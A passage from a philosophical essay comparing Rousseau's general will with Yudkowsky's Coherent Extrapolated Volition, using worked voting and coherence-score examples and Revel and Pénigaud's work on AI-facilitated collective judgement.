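The two procedures look alike when a proposal fails, since the village stays as it was. They give different results when a proposal has a majority but too little coherence. Suppose the country now drives on the left, but 600 of Runciman and Sen's drivers prefer the right and 400 prefer the left. A majority vote would move everyone to the right, and the new law would bind the 400 too. If each driver gains or loses one point by the switch, the proposal's coherence is 600 − 2 × 400 = −200, so the AI would leave the old rule in place.

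Rousseau also says, in Book II, that the sovereign cannot burden citizens with anything useless to the community. He would presumably leave the choice of pizza toppings to individuals, as in Arbital's account, although he makes the sovereign the judge of what is useful.

Leaving a contested matter alone can favour one side. In Estlund's example of the well, the road and the school, the majorities form a cycle, so whichever project the village has, two of the three neighbours would rather have another. If the village can afford only one, each switch scores 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 under the coherence formula, and the village keeps the project it already has. This ends the cycle only by favouring those who like the existing project.

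### CEV and the earlier readings of Rousseau

The step from Fred's decision to his volition resembles the doctrine Arrow summarised, in which each person has an everyday ordering and a truer one. Yudkowsky names the conditions that make the second ordering truer but does not say how an AI would calculate it. Runciman and Sen rejected this division and gave each player in the prisoner's dilemma a single selfish ordering.

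The merging step, however, can reach their contract without making either prisoner less selfish. If the starting point is six years each and both stay silent, each saves four years, so the coherence is 8. If only the first confesses, he saves five years and the second loses four, so the coherence is 5 − 2 × 4 = −3. The AI would choose silence for both, and it could also be the third party who enforces the agreement. CEV therefore combines Arrow's account of the individual with something close to Runciman and Sen's account of the group.

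It also shares the limits of their account. If the drivers split 500 to 500, the two rules are equally coherent compared with having no rule, and the formula favours neither. Yudkowsky accepts a similar gap on a larger scale. He allows that different starting rules might lead to different stable outcomes, each best by its own standard, and does not mind which one people reach as long as it is a good place to live. Neither account gives an answer in a zero-sum dispute. Each metre of land scores 1 − 2 = −1, whether Anna gains it from Bruno or he gains it from her.

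The jury theorem is a looser match because it deals with mistakes at a different stage. Suppose a village has a clean spring and a foul one, and 45 of its 100 people choose the clean one while 55 choose the foul one. A majority vote counts the mistaken choices, so the foul spring wins. An AI that had tested the water would predict that all 100 would choose the clean spring if they knew which was foul, so their extrapolated wishes would all agree. Extrapolation removes each person's mistake before anyone adds up the wishes, so it works even if most people are wrong.

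Something like Condorcet's cancelling could still occur among the AI's own mistakes. Yudkowsky suggests that the wishes of a whole population might be easier to predict than those of one person. If the AI overestimates some people's generosity and underestimates others', the errors offset one another in the total. But he also worries that a ban on simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious could introduce systematic biases. The AI would then misjudge everyone in the same direction, and a larger population would not help, just as it did not help when all the citizens believed the same newspaper.

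Dobrescu's curve has little in common with CEV. Greater disagreement lengthens the curve and raises his estimate of the general interest, whereas in CEV it lowers coherence and makes the AI less likely to act.

### Keeping private wills out

The best argument that the two procedures are the same kind of operation is that each is meant to give people a common will without adding anyone's private will to it. Rousseau says that a citizen who gives himself to everyone gives himself to nobody, so he can promise that each will, in the words Hatch quotes, "obey only himself". Yudkowsky says that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that CEV never hands humanity's future to an external god.

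Rousseau and Yudkowsky also guard against private wills in much the same way. Rousseau does not allow a law to name anyone. Yudkowsky says that anyone may advise him on how to design the AI, but that he will delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Dennis, an imaginary man who thinks he ought to own the world, can then recommend only a general policy, and has no reason to think that a policy of giving one person the world would choose him.

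Neither man expects the remainder to cover everything or to please everyone. Rousseau says that a will can be general without being unanimous, and *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that CEV does not require people to agree on every issue. Both also take what people will as the standard, instead of starting from a list of good things. *Position* criticizes CEV for being "volitional all the way down", and Azuma similarly reads Rousseau as saying that the general will itself creates the standard of the public good.

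This is a strong case that the two operations have the same purpose, but a weaker one that they have the same procedure. Rousseau applies his test to every law, whereas Yudkowsky deletes names only from advice about the AI's design. Once the AI is running, people's extrapolated wishes may name particular individuals, which is how Bruno's cheaper exemption got through.

### Prediction instead of a vote

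Rousseau would probably have rejected CEV regardless of how it combines people's wishes. At the start of Book II he says that power can be transferred but will cannot. The sovereign may say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but it cannot say that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," so he wants the AI to act today on wishes it predicts people will have later.

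A defender of CEV could answer that the AI predicts people's own will, whereas Rousseau was worried about submitting to somebody else's. But Rousseau required a free vote even on the proposals of his lawgiver, who is wiser than the people and wants only their good. He says nobody can be sure that the proposals agree with the general will until the people have voted on them, so an accurate forecast of the vote would not replace it.

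*Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes a related argument about AI systems that combine people's values. It reads Rousseau as saying that individuals help to create the general will, rather than being "just data generators" for it, and that they make its decisions legitimate by recommitting to it after seeing the result. Canon, in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*, likewise bases legitimacy on the citizens' capacity to declare their common good. CEV does not require people to do anything. The AI could extrapolate Anna's wishes while she slept, without her ever learning what they were.

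CEV is easier to reconcile with Rousseau if the general will is separate from voting. *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will* finds two conceptions in the *Social Contract*. CEV fits only the one in which the general will is a fact about the society that the people's decisions may fail to reflect, because an AI might discover such a fact but could not make the people's decision for them.

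Azuma's plan, as The Japan Times (2015) described it, would use people's online traces to make their combined desires visible. This falls between a vote and CEV. People produce the traces themselves, but not to make a law, and nobody asks them to accept the result.

Yudkowsky has a partial reply, because he does not mean prediction to replace voting forever. He expects CEV to turn into direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to agree with their volitions. On this account, CEV gives humanity time to grow up before it governs itself. The AI is therefore more like Rousseau's lawgiver than like his assembly, except that the lawgiver has no power to make laws and leaves once his work is done.

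The two accounts also differ on how someone who disagrees with the result should respond. Rousseau's outvoted citizen is supposed to conclude that he was mistaken about the general will. Yudkowsky says that CEV has no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his mind if it did something he disagreed with. He does not want the AI to display its reasoning, because he thinks people should work out their own philosophies. Someone who disagrees with CEV therefore keeps more intellectual independence than Rousseau's citizen but has less political power, since Rousseau's citizen can argue for repeal and vote again.

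Rousseau thought it important to keep that power. He says in Book IV that political institutions should not be made so strong that nobody can suspend them, and Azuma stresses that Rousseau's people may replace their government whenever they please. Yudkowsky gives the programmers an off switch, but he expects them eventually to make their last decision and start the AI irrevocably. After that, the AI would change its rules or shut down if extrapolated humanity wanted it to, but living people could not make it do so by voting, at least until direct votes had replaced CEV.

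### Who sets the weights

The coherence scores for the village depend on two numbers, k and the threshold, that nobody in the village chose. The table lists the measures that would pass under other settings.

| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 8 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Well, school, exemption | Well, school | School |
| k = 2 | Well, school | Well, school | School |
| k = 8 | Well, school | Well | None |

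The same wishes give five different results. With a threshold of 10, the AI does not dig the well, the only measure nobody opposes, and in two cases it builds the school over Clara's objection. The results also depend on the units. If a point of Clara's dissatisfaction counted ten times as much as a point of Anna's or Bruno's, the school would score 15 − 2 × 10 = −5 with k = 2 and would fail at every threshold in the table.

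Arbital raises the resulting objection that whoever picks a way of combining people's wishes is "the one saying how to combine it". It replies that some choices are still fairer than others, and that people can agree on a method more easily before they know what it will produce. It compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept the same experimental method. The comparison helps less with k than with questions of fact, because someone who likes things as they are can see in advance that a high k suits him.

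Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers have influence. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes. He tries to limit that influence by allowing them perhaps three attempts if the first version of CEV turns out badly. He puts this at 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking freely among the nine combinations of settings in the table would take 3.2 bits, twice his limit, and an actual design would have many more than two settings. Humanity could later replace the programmers' rule, but that rule would help determine whether it did.

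Hibbard objected in 2005 that Yudkowsky's theory discounts politics before superintelligence. The objection is especially strong here, because people would have to settle the weights, or leave them to the programmers, before the AI could merge anyone's wishes.

Rousseau answers the question of who decides differently. He says in Book I that majority rule is itself a convention and presupposes unanimity at least once. Everyone who joins the state must first agree to the social contract, and anyone who refuses is a foreigner among the citizens. Once the state exists, living there counts as consent. Such consent is doubtful even in a small republic, and it would mean nothing under a superintelligence that governed the whole planet, because nobody could move away.

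If Rousseau is counting votes, he needs no units, but the state must still set the size of the majority and decide who counts as a citizen. On readings that treat the pluses and minuses as amounts of interest, someone must also choose the units. Both procedures therefore require a prior choice about how to combine many wills into one.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, draw a stronger conclusion from this dependence on rules. They read Rousseau's general will as both the outcome of a majority vote under certain conditions and the decision each person would reach after due reflection. The latter is close to an extrapolated volition. But they hold that the collective will is "fundamentally indeterminate", so it does not exist in advance for any procedure to discover. Reasonable representations of it are possible, and a people needs them to govern itself,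 but each can be challenged.

In one of their examples, seven voters rank three candidates. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If each voter names one favourite, A wins with four of the seven votes. Under the *Borda count*, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 9 points to A's 8 and C's 4. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different winners from the same rankings.

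Rousseau could reply that his assembly votes yes or no on one law at a time. A would beat B four to three and C by the same margin, so the order of the votes would not matter in this case. But Revel and Pénigaud also point to majorities that form a circle, where the result of successive votes can depend on who makes the proposals and in what order. Extrapolation would not help unless it changed the rankings. If seven fully informed people still ranked the candidates this way, the AI would face the same choice of rule.

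Their other main argument is that what people say they want depends on how they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, and a public one makes them answer for their choice, so the two can produce different results from the same people. In CEV, this difficulty moves to the extrapolation, where someone has to decide which conditions reveal what a person really wants.

Revel and Pénigaud also connect the collective will with existing systems. Pol.is, a public consultation platform, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, use *bridging*, which means they favour statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second bridges better because at least 30% of each party approves of it, while only 10% of Republicans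 approve of the first.

The coherence formula would rank them in the opposite order. With 100 people in each party, the first statement has 90 supporters and the second has 65. If everyone else is equally opposed and k is 2, they score −130 and −205, so both fail, but the first comes closer to passing. Bridging rewards support that is spread across groups, which the formula does not measure. Bridging also makes groups part of the calculation, whereas Rousseau preferred no groups within the state.

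Bridging has its own flaw in that it can treat rare opinions as representative. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans who agree with one another about everything and 100 Democrats who do the same, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a couple of opinions. Those opinions would count as bridging, and therefore as representative, although the other 198 people do not hold them.

Because every such method has a choice built into it, Revel and Pénigaud want people to treat the results as a compass, which can help a group see where it might agree but leaves the decision to the group. They warn against using an AI's summary of the collective will to settle a binding decision. CEV would give its result far more force, because the AI would act on it. For Rousseau, the general will is also binding on everyone, but only after the citizens have voted.
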